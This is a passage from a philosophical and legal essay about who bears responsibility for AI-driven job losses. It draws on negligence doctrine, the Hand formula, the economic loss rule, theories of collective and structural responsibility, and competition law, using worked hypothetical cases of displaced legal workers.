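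The same remedy would fit Lena's case less well. Sindell could at least point to an illness that she said came from DES, but Lena can't show that she would have got one of the 19 posts her city lost to AI. Suppose each post was worth $20,000 more than the job the applicant took instead, for a total of $380,000. A firm that cut five of the posts would pay $100,000. The court would have to share the total among all 319 rejected applicants, including the 300 who would have failed anyway, and each would get about $1,190.

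A bigger obstacle is that market-share liability presupposes a wrongful product. Mosk's main reason for the rule was that negligent defendants, rather than an innocent plaintiff, should bear the cost. Sindell alleged that the makers knew or should have known that DES could cause cancer, failed to test it properly and gave no warning. Without a requirement of wrongdoing, the rule would make every successful bakery pay its struggling rivals in proportion to the bread it sold. A court could use market shares to divide a bill among the law firms or their software suppliers, but only after someone had shown that they did something wrong, such as ignoring a harm they could foresee and cheaply reduce.

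## Testing for negligence and culpable inaction

Charging the law firms in Lena's city with negligence would not require showing that they wanted her to fail. Lumen Learning, which publishes online course materials, lists four elements of negligence: a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. John, who started the treadmill, had a duty to look out for people on the gym's machines. He breached it by pressing a button without finding out what it did. Pressing it caused Mary to fall, and the damage was her broken arm. John's intentions don't affect whether he was negligent. If Mary had already been falling when he pressed the button, or had landed unhurt, he would have been just as careless but would owe her nothing.

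Good intentions are not a defence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to make it safer but made it more dangerous, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable, because the standard was the care a reasonable person would have taken.

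### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug checked its ropes badly while moving other barges, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because it should have had someone aboard during working hours.

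He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures. Suppose it costs $10 a day to keep the bargee aboard, and an accident would do $50,000 of damage that he could prevent. If the chance of an accident on a busy winter day is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 and he should be there. If it is 1 in 10,000 on a quiet day, the expected loss is only $5 and he may go ashore.

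In the ten-firm case, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs but could stop at 35 per cent. Stopping there would cost one firm $2.48 million a year and spare 315 people a loss of $35,000 each, or about $11 million in total. The loss is certain in the model, so P is 1. Since $2.48 million is much less than $11 million, the firm appears negligent.

But by the same formula, the firm would be negligent to automate even the easiest job. Integration costs almost nothing for that job, so the firm gains $33,250 ($35,000 in savings less $1,750 in lost sales), while the worker loses $35,000. A baker would likewise be negligent for opening a shop if her profit was smaller than her rival's loss. A test of carelessness should not amount to a ban on automation and a good deal of ordinary competition.

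### Whether a transfer counts as a loss

The flour in Hand's case sank in a river and was lost to everyone, but much of what a displaced worker loses goes to someone else. The table shows what happens in the model if one firm cuts back from 66.5 to 35 per cent while the other nine carry on as before.

| Who is affected | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| The firm's workers | +$11.0 million |
| The nine rival firms | +$5.0 million |
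| The firm itself | −$2.5 million |
| Customers, who pay higher prices | −$5.5 million |
| Everyone together | +$8.0 million |

The $8 million is what the firm no longer spends on integrating AI. The other amounts in the table are transfers. By this measure, automating the easiest job wastes nothing, because the worker's loss equals the combined gains of the firm and the customers minus the rivals' losses. Automating the 500th job wastes the $25,000 spent on integration.

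Some economists extend their argument about the two bakers to the courts and think judges should care only about the waste. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, notes the usual objection, that courts also care about unjust transfers of wealth. He gives the economists' argument little weight, partly because courts haven't relied on it when refusing compensation.

It is better to use the net figure to judge whether the firm was wasteful, and to judge the transfer separately, by whether the rules behind it are justifiable. Counting transfers in full seems a mistake because it leads to the ban on automation. Ignoring them also seems a mistake, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to a ruined worker as to a client who barely notices a smaller bill.

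Both the waste and the workers' loss depend on how much of their pay the workers recover. If they recovered 80 per cent instead of 30, the same restraint would spare them only $3.15 million and would cost the firm $2.87 million. The net gain to everyone would be about $0.1 million. A firm would therefore not be careless in letting staff go if it had good reason to expect them to find comparable work soon.

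The formula works better for particular precautions than for whole activities. Nobody suggested that the owner of the *Anna C* should stop using barges. Suppose that spending $4,000 per displaced worker on early notice and retraining would raise the share of pay each worker recovers from 30 to 50 per cent, a gain of $10,000 a year. A firm that automated without taking this precaution would be careless by Hand's test, however good its reasons for automating.

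### Why a court would still find no duty

An American court would probably dismiss a negligence claim against the firm anyway, because the firm had no duty to protect other people's incomes. The Supreme Court of California rejected a claim on this ground in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), in an opinion by Justice Cuéllar. A gas storage site near Los Angeles began to leak in October 2015, and the company took four months to stop the leak. About 15,000 people moved out, and local businesses, including a taekwondo school and a day care centre, lost many of their customers and sued for the lost income.

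Cuéllar held that the gas company owed the businesses nothing in negligence, even if its carelessness had caused the leak. Their losses were "purely economic", meaning they had lost money without suffering injury or property damage. He cited similar decisions against employees who sued for lost wages after a flood or an explosion closed their workplaces.

The court's main worry was that it would find no clear limit on who could claim. The businesses wanted compensation for everyone trading within five miles of the leak, but Cuéllar saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1 miles. The businesses' suppliers and employees had lost money too. Foreseeability doesn't set a limit, because the company could have foreseen all of these losses.

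Courts make exceptions, mainly when someone mishandles a transaction meant to benefit the person who loses money. A notary who carelessly prepares a will may have to pay the intended heir. New Jersey's highest court went further in 1985, when it let an airline sue over a railway fire that had closed its terminal. The court required victims to belong to a group the defendant could have identified in advance, so foreseeable financial loss alone was not enough. Few other courts have followed this ruling.

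Martin, the paralegal whose firm replaced him with software, seems to meet even this stricter requirement, since the firm knew his name and salary. But he had a contract with the firm. Farnsworth explains that when one party to a contract causes the other a financial loss, courts generally leave the matter to contract law, because the parties could have agreed beforehand who would bear the risk. Lena had no contract, but no firm could have identified her in advance. In both cases the firm could also argue that it was only competing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on torts, tort law doesn't protect people's interest in having adequate resources, or in the continued availability of the people they rely on.

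Several of the courts' reasons for refusing compensation concern the running of courts, so they may not apply to moral responsibility. A judge who can't find a sensible boundary for compensation has a good reason not to award it, but a manager doesn't need a boundary to see what will happen to her own staff. The loss is also no less serious because it is financial, and Farnsworth calls the opposite view "mostly nonsense".

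The argument from contract is also weaker for workers than for businesses. After eighty rejections, Lena cannot realistically demand a long notice period from the next firm that offers her a job. Courts sometimes add that victims of economic loss can insure themselves more cheaply than defendants can. But while a restaurant can buy insurance against an interruption to its business, a paralegal would struggle to find a policy against automation.

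Competition is the exception, because Parr's defence of it is moral as well as legal. So morality, like the courts, should not require firms to refrain from automating, but it should forbid them to ignore an inexpensive way to reduce the harm, which the courts allow.

### Blame for what one did not know

A managing partner might say it never occurred to her that beginners would have nowhere left to learn. This would not help her in court under the reasonable-person standard, but it may still affect whether she deserves blame.

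The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses people far more often than we suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument with the example of John, who presses a treadmill button because he thinks it is a light switch. He is to blame for pressing it only if he is to blame for his mistake. He can't choose his beliefs at will, so he can be to blame for the mistake only because of something he did earlier, such as throwing away the operating booklet. But he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he took the booklet for an advertisement, we have to ask whether that mistake was his fault too. He is therefore to blame only if we can trace his ignorance back to something he knew was wrong when he did it, and often there may be no such act.

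George Sher and Joseph Raz argue that people can be blameworthy without knowingly doing wrong. In *Who Knew?* (2009), Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long dispute with the staff distracts her and she forgets the dog. She never chose to endanger it, yet most people would blame her. Sher thinks she is to blame because she should have remembered and her failure came from her own attitudes and dispositions. Raz thinks we can be responsible when abilities we normally rely on, such as memory, fail.

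Rosen and Zimmerman are right that it seems unfair to blame someone for a lapse she had no chance to prevent. But on Zimmerman's version of their view, a person is blameworthy only if she was consciously aware of the wrong at the time. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. An employer that benefits from not thinking about its former staff could escape blame this way.

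The dispute matters less for large companies, because they often choose what to find out. Suppose a board plans to replace some staff and rejects a cheap study of what will happen to them because the results might be embarrassing. If the directors know they ought to find out, even Rosen and Zimmerman can trace the company's later ignorance to something the directors knew was wrong. The two sides would disagree about a firm of four busy partners who never thought about what would happen to the staff they replaced. Rosen and Zimmerman would probably excuse them, whereas Sher would ask whether a decent partner would have noticed the harm, and whether these partners failed to notice because they didn't care.

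### Forecasts of job losses, and hindsight

People who publicly predicted a harm have a weak claim that they didn't know about the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report.

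Blame doesn't seem to require knowledge. In an example of Rosen's, Dorfman buys arsenic from a notorious liar and puts it in his wife's tea. He had no good reason to trust the seller, so he didn't strictly know it was arsenic, but he believed it was, and it killed her. He is as much to blame as if he had known. Likewise, executives who believed their own forecasts can't excuse themselves by saying that the forecasts were unproven and so didn't count as knowledge.

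Philosophers disagree about how specific the belief has to be. Zimmerman thinks a person must foresee the kind of event that occurs, while others think a general expectation of harm is enough. A prediction that entry-level office jobs will disappear seems specific enough for both views, even though it doesn't mention Lena.

A better reply is that some forecasts may be advertising, since a system that can do the work of half a company's junior staff is an attractive product. A forecast the speaker didn't believe isn't evidence of what they foresaw, although they may be to blame for misleading people.

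A sincere forecast is also a warning, and we expect careful manufacturers to give warnings. Judith Sindell complained that the makers of the drug DES had given none. A developer that publishes a forecast therefore deserves some credit for candour, though it can no longer claim ignorance. Employers and governments that hear the warning can't claim ignorance either.

Whether a warning is enough depends on what else the developer could do cheaply, such as monitoring the combined effects of its systems. Uncertainty doesn't remove the need for such precautions. If a developer sees a one in ten chance of a $50 billion loss, the expected loss is $5 billion, and a measure that would reduce it by even 1% is worth taking if it costs less than $50 million.

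People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone for not foreseeing what became obvious only later. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that negligence depends on what was knowable at the time, and cites work by Kamin and Rachlinski. In their 1995 experiment, some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for more flood protection. Three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the participants who were told that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent.

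To guard against this, we have to date the evidence. The first version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues appeared in August 2025, so a law firm that stopped hiring beginners in early 2023 could not have read it, but one that stopped in 2026 could have. The same caution applies if the predicted losses never happen. A developer that expected them and took no precautions will have been lucky, just as a drunk driver is lucky to get home without hitting anyone.

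### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Doing nothing can also be culpable. Maeve McKeown's chapter *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024) divides structural injustices partly by who could have stopped them. An injustice is pure if nobody intended or could have foreseen it and no agent is able to remedy it. It is avoidable if it was foreseeable and agents who could remedy it fail to do so. It is deliberate if powerful agents maintain it because they benefit from it.

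McKeown's example of an avoidable injustice is housing deprivation like Sandy's, since landlords could charge less and governments could give poor families rent vouchers. Her example of a deliberate one is sweatshop labour, which she thinks multinational clothing companies perpetuate by lobbying and setting themselves lax standards. She doubts there are any pure cases. She suggests climate change as a candidate because dealing with it may require a different economic system, but it fits her definition badly, since scientists have foreseen it for decades.

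The division matters because Young thought contributors to structural injustice share a responsibility without blame. McKeown holds that agents bear moral responsibility if they deliberately perpetuate an injustice, or could alleviate it and don't. But one agent may be able to avoid an injustice that another can't. None of the ten firms can prevent all the job losses, though each can reduce them slightly. A government could do much more, for instance by taxing automation or paying for retraining.

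Bufacchi objects that McKeown doesn't analyse intention closely enough, which makes the deliberate class hard to apply to AI. Martin's firm intended to eliminate his job, but it didn't need him to be poor afterwards. It would have saved just as much if he had found a better job the next day. A clothing company that relies on sweatshops does need workers with few alternatives, because that keeps their wages low. To show that AI job losses are a deliberate injustice, we would need evidence that someone profits from the weak position of displaced workers and acts to preserve it.

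Other writers have applied McKeown's classes to AI, though not to job losses. Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, treats the harm from mining minerals for AI as avoidable because it is foreseeable, and the exploitation of workers in AI supply chains as deliberate because companies maintain the structures that produce it. For job losses, the evidence would have to look something like this:

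| Class | Evidence that would place AI job losses in it |
|---|---|
| Pure | Records from the time show that nobody had good reason to expect the losses, and no government or group of firms could have remedied them |
| Avoidable | Officials or employers had good warning and an affordable remedy, and did not use it |
| Deliberate | Documents or lobbying show that employers or developers worked to keep displaced workers insecure because they profited from it |

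Public forecasts of future losses make it hard to call those losses pure misfortune. The forecasts are not evidence of deliberate injustice, because people can predict something without wanting it. If a company lobbied against unemployment benefits so that desperate applicants would accept lower pay, that would be better evidence.

Governments are the most likely to be responsible for an avoidable injustice. But critics would have to show that the losses are real and unjust, and name a remedy that the government could have used. It isn't yet clear from the employment figures how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI. Suppose a ministry learns that 1,000 graduates each have an even chance of losing $20,000 because of AI, an expected loss of $10 million. A $3 million scheme would halve that loss, a reduction of $5 million. By Hand's formula, the ministry would be negligent to reject the scheme,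 unless the $3 million would do more good elsewhere.

Jude Browne, writing in the same collection, describes how a structural injustice can become one based on fault. A ministry may have had a good excuse for having no plan for junior office workers in 2022, but still having none in 2027, after years of public forecasts and payroll studies, would be much harder to excuse.

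## Finding a group that can be held responsible

Calling a ministry negligent for having no plan assumes that the ministry itself can know things and make decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether any group can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, some hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, while others think that groups such as companies can be responsible independently of their members.

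If every partner and official has an excuse, Lena may still have grounds for resentment if a firm or a government was at fault. Even Estlund can accept this because, as Collins notes, he allows that the culprits behind an injustice may be collective agents.

### When an organisation is an agent

Peter French gave an early defence of corporate responsibility in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has intentions of its own if it has an internal decision structure, meaning a chart of who answers to whom and rules for telling which decisions are the company's. In his example, three executives decide whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. One might vote to join to please his boss, and another because she trusts a colleague's report. But French thought that if they follow the company's procedures and their decision fits its policies, Gulf joins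 the cartel for reasons of its own.

Manuel Velasquez objected in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that a company can act only when people act for it, so those people are responsible. He also feared that blaming companies would let guilty managers escape. French showed that we can describe a company as having reasons, but someone like Velasquez can reply that this description is only shorthand for what the executives agreed.

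The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how we describe a decision. Suppose a law firm has three partners and a policy of closing its junior posts if and only if AI does the work well enough and the firm can recruit experienced staff later.

| | Does AI do the work well enough? | Can the firm recruit experienced staff later? | Should it close the junior posts? |
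|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each partner's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so the firm would contradict itself if it adopted all three majority views. If the partners vote only on the conclusion, the posts stay open. If they vote on the premises and accept what follows, the firm closes the posts even though two of its three partners think it shouldn't.

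If the partners vote on three conditions separately, the firm can reach a conclusion that none of them accepts. Suppose the third condition is that clients are content with AI's work, and each partner doubts a different condition but accepts the other two. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the firm closes the posts even though all three partners think it should keep them.

The paradox can also arise when most members of a group support a conclusion but most reject each ground for it. In a case Pettit discusses in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but if all three vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail.

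Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem altogether. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no rule can guarantee consistent and complete judgments on connected issues if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives the members equal weight and treats every issue alike. A group that wants to be consistent must give up one of these conditions, for instance by letting its answers on some issues determine its answers on others. Pettit thinks that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in this way has a mind of its own.

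That conclusion seems too strong. The partners chose the procedure and can drop it whenever they dislike the result. They can also vote insincerely. If Ben wants to keep the posts, he can say that AI does the work badly, and the first premise then fails by two votes to one. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests Pettit's idea on court decisions. If a court had a mind of its own, its stated reasoning should count equally as precedent whether most of its judges supported it or only a minority did. The study found no such gap between the group's attitudes and those of its members.

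A firm may be responsible even without a mind of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit require that a responsible group face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge its options, and control which one it takes. A law firm can meet these conditions in an ordinary partners' meeting. Someone can put the future of beginners on the agenda, the partners can look at the evidence, and the firm can act on their decision.

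Holding the firm responsible also makes sense when no partner did anything wrong. If the three partners voted honestly and the firm closed posts they all wanted to keep, we can fairly criticise the firm for using a procedure that didn't include asking them about the result. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains, whether a group's responsibility passes to its members is a separate question. The firm's receptionist isn't to blame for its hiring policy, but a partner who hid evidence from the others would be, and a fine on the firm shouldn't protect him.

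### Strangers who fail to organise

Most of the people who contributed to Lena's difficulties don't belong to the same organisation. Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that even strangers can be to blame for what they fail to do together. In one of her cases, a passenger on an underground train attacks another while several strangers look on. Anyone who stepped in alone might get hurt, but a few of them together could easily stop the attacker. She thought we could hold the strangers responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person would see what they needed to do.

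*Collective Responsibilities*, a later discussion of such cases, grants that we wouldn't blame a passenger for failing to intervene alone. But it says we would blame each passenger for not trying to gather the others, and it agrees with Held that we would also blame the passengers as a collection.

Held's other main case is closer to Lena's. Passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building, disagree about how to free him, and are still arguing when he dies. Held thought they could be to blame for not settling on a way to decide. They aren't to blame for failing to use the best method, since they couldn't tell which it was.

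The partners of Lena's law firms can't tell just by looking whether the city needs a joint training scheme, a new college course or nothing at all. In early 2023 they might not even have noticed a problem. But they have had years to arrange a meeting, far longer than the minutes the passers-by had.

### Who had the duty

If the passengers had a duty to stop the attack, it is unclear who had it. They were an unorganised collection, but Schwenkenbecher (2014) notes in *The limits of joint duties* that several philosophers think people in some such groups can act jointly.

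Collins argued in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) that only a group with a decision procedure can have duties as a group. Strangers each have a duty to take steps towards forming such a group. On the train, that could mean shouting "let's grab him" or getting up when somebody else shouts it. In Lena's city, a partner could write to the other firms and propose a training scheme. If she makes a serious attempt and nobody answers, she has fulfilled her duty.

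A partner who never writes that letter may be negligent by Hand's test. Suppose the letter and a few meetings would use $2,000 worth of her time and have a 5 per cent chance of producing a scheme that does $200,000 more good than it costs. The expected benefit is $10,000, so it is careless not to try.

The main objection to Collins is that she misdescribes what went wrong. The victim on the train would complain that the passengers didn't stop the attack, not that they failed to take steps towards forming a group that could have stopped it. The duties Collins describes can also disappear when people are bad enough. Each of Estlund's two surgeons knew that the other would refuse to operate, so proposing an operation would have been pointless. It then seems that neither broke a duty to organise, and the pair never became a group that could have a duty to save the patient. Collins could reply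 that each should have offered anyway, since neither could be quite certain that the other would refuse.

Bill Wringe and Gunnar Björnsson avoid this problem by allowing unorganised collections of people to have obligations. Wringe argues in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) that a collection can have an obligation without being an agent, as long as its members can act on it. Björnsson argues in *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) that several people can share an obligation that none of them has alone. On his view, the two surgeons were together obliged to save the patient, because they would have saved him if both had cared as they should.

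Wringe's critics say that an obligation should guide somebody's decisions, and a collection of people doesn't make decisions. If each person has to work out her own part anyway, the collection's obligation seems to add nothing. Björnsson's view has a similar weakness, because it doesn't help a surgeon who cares decide what to do when her colleague doesn't care.

For Lena's purposes, Collins's view is more useful, because it gives each partner something to do. Björnsson's is better at describing the failure if none of them does it. Neither gives Lena anyone to sue, since an unorganised collection has no bank account. (Young also distinguished a responsibility that individuals share from one that a group has as a group.)

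### Sorting the candidates

According to Browne and McKeown, Jonathan Wolff thinks repairing a structural injustice always requires an agent of change and a pathway for reform. Only some of the groups people blame for job losses could be such an agent.

| Candidate | Kind of group | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| An employer | Group agent | Its own posts, and how it treats the staff it replaces |
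| An AI developer | Group agent | What it sells, what it warns about and how far it helps customers replace staff |
| The AI industry | Unorganised collection, with some coordination | Nothing yet as a group, though each company may be at fault for not helping to organise it |
| A state | Group agent | Its laws, taxes and benefits, and its failure to change them |
| Consumers | Unorganised collection | Nothing as a group, though each person can answer for her own choices |

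A state is the least unified of the group agents. One department may subsidise companies that adopt AI while another pays to retrain the workers those companies replace, much as the three partners' majority views conflicted. But a state can't excuse itself by claiming that nobody was in charge, because it has a cabinet, a budget and a legislature for settling such conflicts.

Consumers are at the other extreme. The millions of people who use a translation app could not meet to discuss what they pay for, though smaller groups of customers could organise more easily. If thirty large companies buy most of the legal work in Lena's city, their legal departments could meet and discuss whether to keep paying for some junior work.

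### Whether the AI industry could organise

The AI industry is the hardest candidate to classify, because its leading companies spent much of 2026 discussing how to act together. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They signed as individuals, so the statement didn't commit any company.

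In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That makes it hard for them to claim that they can't reach each other or never thought of cooperating.

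Companies can endorse a proposal without having a procedure that binds all of them. At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

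The industry is not yet a group agent. Anthropic can decide to admit outside evaluators and then do it, but no committee can make decisions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI together. The companies could probably create such a committee if governments allowed it, since there are few of them and their leaders already respond to each other in public.

Such a committee might still do little for Lena, because these proposals address how fast AI becomes more capable rather than who gains and loses from it. A slower pace could help her indirectly by giving colleges and governments time to adapt, and Amodei does want more time for public deliberation. But a limit on future models wouldn't stop law firms from using the ones they already have, and the labs don't decide how many beginners a law firm hires. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that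 Anthropic has proposed measures for economic disruption, such as wage insurance and an expanded safety net, but these are mostly jobs for a state.

Making the industry a group agent could also be harmful, because a committee with the power to restrain its members for the public's sake can use that power to increase their profits instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

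### What competition law allows

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop rivals from acting as one. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking whether they did any good. The courts judge most other agreements between rivals by their effect on competition.

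The ten-firm case shows why an agreement to slow automation would be hard to maintain. Suppose the firms agreed to automate 35 per cent of their jobs instead of 66.5 per cent.

| Who is affected | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| Workers | +$110 million |
| Owners | +$25 million |
| Customers | −$55 million |
| Everyone together | +$80 million |

The agreement does far more good than harm, but a court would see ten rivals who had raised their profits at their customers' expense, and it would not ordinarily count the workers' gain in the firms' favour. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. European Union law exempts some agreements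 that improve production or technical progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, and here they would pay more.

Courts also don't enforce illegal contracts, so the firms couldn't hold each other to the agreement when breaking it became profitable.

The AI companies already face a lawsuit of this kind. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, but don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

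An illegal agreement requires much less organisation than a group agent does. Rivals can break the law with a shared understanding and no committee, so the industry could lose this case and still be too loosely organised to have duties of its own.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Whatever the motive, a waiver for safety conversations would not cover an agreement about jobs.

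Employers therefore have a partial excuse for not organising, but they can still act together in several ways. American law largely exempts collective bargaining from antitrust law, so employers that negotiate jointly with a union can accept limits on automation, as American port employers did with the dockworkers' union in 2025. Such agreements protect current employees better than they protect applicants like Lena. Rivals can also usually run a joint training scheme, as long as they don't use it to fix wages, prices or the number of posts. And they can lobby together for a law binding them all. The managing partners in Lena's city would be unwise to agree on how many beginners each firm will hire, but they could all sign a letter asking the state to pay for training places.

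## Dividing the work of putting it right

Under Young's social connection model, people who contribute to an unjust process share a duty to help put it right, whether or not they are to blame. A law firm can therefore sign a letter asking the state to pay for training places without admitting that it did anything wrong. The shared duty isn't much use until we know how to divide it, since nobody would expect the same of a legislature, a software company and a paralegal who now works in a warehouse.

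### Five contrasts with liability

Young explained her model by contrasting it with the liability model on five points.

| Question | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The guilty party, which lets everyone else off | Everyone who contributes, even where some are also guilty |
| Is normal practice acceptable? | Yes, and a wrong is a departure from it | Perhaps not, since it may be part of the injustice |
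| Past or future? | Mainly the past: punishing or compensating for something that is over | Mainly the future: changing something that is still going on |
| Who bears the responsibility? | Particular agents, separately from others | All contributors together, each in part |
| How can someone meet it? | Alone, for instance by paying damages | Only by acting with others |

Young didn't want to excuse real culprits. In some clothing factories, managers hire thugs to beat workers, and she considered both the thugs and the managers guilty. But their guilt doesn't release the companies that sell the clothes, or the people who buy them, from responsibility for bad conditions throughout the industry.

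The point about normal practice matters most for Lena. A court would ask whether a firm departed from normal practice, but in her city normal practice is the problem. Clients won't pay for a beginner's time, and each firm hopes to recruit people whom another firm has trained. A firm that departed from these habits would be doing better than the rest.

Young saw no point in demanding compensation from every contributor in proportion to its contribution, because usually nobody can trace the contributions and the process would continue anyway. She warned that if activists got one sweatshop closed, two more would probably open elsewhere.

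Her claim that people can meet this responsibility only by acting with others goes too far. It fits her example of a single shopper, who can't change factory conditions by refusing to buy. But each of the ten firms in the automation model could save some jobs by itself, and a legislature can repeal a bad law on its own. No single firm, however, can change the incentive that leads all ten to automate so much.

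### How much each agent should do

In 2005 Young said that agents with more power over a process have more responsibility for changing it, and left the other details for later work. Her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), gave four considerations, which Guljar (2026) sets out and defends in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*. Power is how much an agent can influence the process, and privilege is how much the agent gains from it. Interest is the agent's stake in changing it, which is usually greatest for the victims. Collective ability is access to a union, an association or another means of acting with others.

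| Agent | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Over what it sells and how it helps customers use it, but not over whom they hire | Income from sales | Weak, if change means fewer sales | Few rivals, already in contact, though competition law limits them |
| Employer | Over its own posts | Lower wage bill | Mixed, since it saves now but will need experienced staff later | Trade associations and joint training schemes |
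| Pension saver | Almost none | Small gains on shares | Mixed | Through the fund, which can vote its shares |
| Displaced worker | Very little | Little beyond cheaper services | Strongest of all | A union, if there is one to join |
| Legislature | Greatest, since it can change the rules for everyone | Tax revenue, less the cost of benefits | Depends on whether displaced workers can sway elections | Already has a procedure for deciding |

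The pension saver is the easiest to overlook. Suppose Omar, a nurse, has $100,000 in a pension fund that invests a tenth of its money in AI companies. If their shares rise by 20 per cent, he gains $2,000. He can't influence those companies by himself, but a fund with 500,000 members like him would own $5 billion of their shares, and the companies would listen to its managers. Writing to the fund is probably the most useful thing Omar can do.

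The people with the most power are often not the ones with the most privilege. In the ten-firm case, customers gain about twenty times as much from automation as the owners do. If the work of putting things right were divided in proportion to gains, customers would have to do about 95 per cent of it. Yet the firms decide how many jobs to automate, and an ordinary customer has almost no effect on the number.

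The same person can also both gain and lose from AI. Martin, the displaced paralegal, may have a pension fund like Omar's. Counting him as a beneficiary because his AI shares rose by $2,000 would be absurd, so privilege should mean what someone gains overall.

Assigning heavier duties to organised agents because of their collective ability gives firms a perverse incentive not to form an association. Collins's duty to take steps towards organising closes this loophole, since a firm that could easily have joined with others can't use its isolation as an excuse.

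The most uncomfortable conflict is between interest and power. Martin has more reason than anyone to want change but almost no power to bring it about, while the developer has more power and a good commercial reason to leave things alone. If a strong interest in change adds to a person's duty, Martin has to work harder because he lost his job. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) reports the philosopher Carol Gould's objection that the model comes close to blaming victims.

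Young replied that victims know things that well-meaning outsiders don't. She cited research showing that when employers arranged inspections of their own factories without involving the workers, the schemes often achieved nothing or made the workers' lives worse. She also accepted that workers who can't safely organise need support from others.

What victims know about a harm is a good reason to listen to them, but a poor reason to give them more work. Lena may know that every advertisement for a "junior" post in her city asks for two years' experience, which the partners who write the advertisements may never have noticed. It is reasonable to ask her to spend an afternoon explaining this to a committee, but not to run a campaign while she looks for a job.

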